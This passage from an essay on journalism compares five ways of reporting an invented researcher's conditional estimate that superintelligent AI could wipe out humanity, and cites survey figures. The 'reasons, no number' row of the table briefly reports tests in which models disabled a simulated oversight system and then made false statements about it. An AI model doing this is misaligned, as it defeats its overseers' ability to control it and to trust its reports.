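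A milder rule would keep personal probabilities out of headlines and allow them in the text only with the outcome, the deadline, any conditions and the speaker's reasons. Under this rule, reporters could not have published Hubinger's number until somebody asked him for his reasons. They could have immediately reported his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which was arguably the more important news.

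### One estimate written five ways

Suppose Lind, an invented AI researcher, tells a reporter that if companies build superintelligence before 2050, it has an 8% chance of wiping out humanity by then. She says the 8% is a guess, and puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence before 2050 at 50%. The comparison figures in the table are real.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
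| Bare headline | AI has 8% chance of wiping out humanity, expert says | 10 |
| Balanced pair | Lind puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2050 at 8%, but another researcher calls the idea science fiction. | 21 |
| Range across groups | If companies build superintelligence before 2050, Lind sees an 8% chance that it wipes out humanity by then. In a survey that assumed human-level AI by 2070, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among top forecasters and 6% among AI experts. | 45 |
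| Weight of evidence | AI researchers broadly agree that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, but in a 2023 survey, 59% of respondents put the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it within a century below 10%, and 41% put it at 10% or more. | 48 |
| Reasons, no number | Lind fears that companies will build AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal at all costs have disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. She expects most such faults to show up in testing but worries that companies in a race will not stop to fix them. | 66 |

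The headline is the easiest to understand, but it omits the deadline and the condition. Lind's overall estimate of the risk from superintelligence by 2050 is 0.50 × 8%, or 4%, so the headline doubles it.

The balanced pair restores the deadline but still omits the condition. Readers can't tell whether most of the field or almost nobody agrees with the other researcher, or why that researcher thinks Lind is wrong.

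The range across groups lets readers see that Lind's estimate is fairly high but not extreme. They also have to keep track of three percentages and three dates. The comparison is rough because Lind's figure covers a much shorter period than the others but assumes a more powerful technology.

The weight-of-evidence sentence gives the best picture of the field, but it no longer mentions Lind, and the survey asked about a broader outcome over a longer period. The sentence could also be shorter. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* covered the same survey in one line, with a median of 5% from nearly 3,000 experts, but the median alone doesn't show how much they disagreed.

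Only the version with reasons gives readers an argument to examine. They can ask whether the laboratory tests resemble real use, or whether companies would ignore a fault. But they can't tell whether Lind thinks the danger is closer to 8% or 80%. This version is also 66 words long, more than six times the length of the headline, which is a minor drawback in an article but too long for a phone alert.

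An editor can combine the versions, for instance by putting Lind's fear of losing control in the headline and her reasons, her conditional 8% and the survey results in the text. The editor could also add a short sentence saying that Lind calls the 8% a guess, since readers would otherwise not know how well founded it is.
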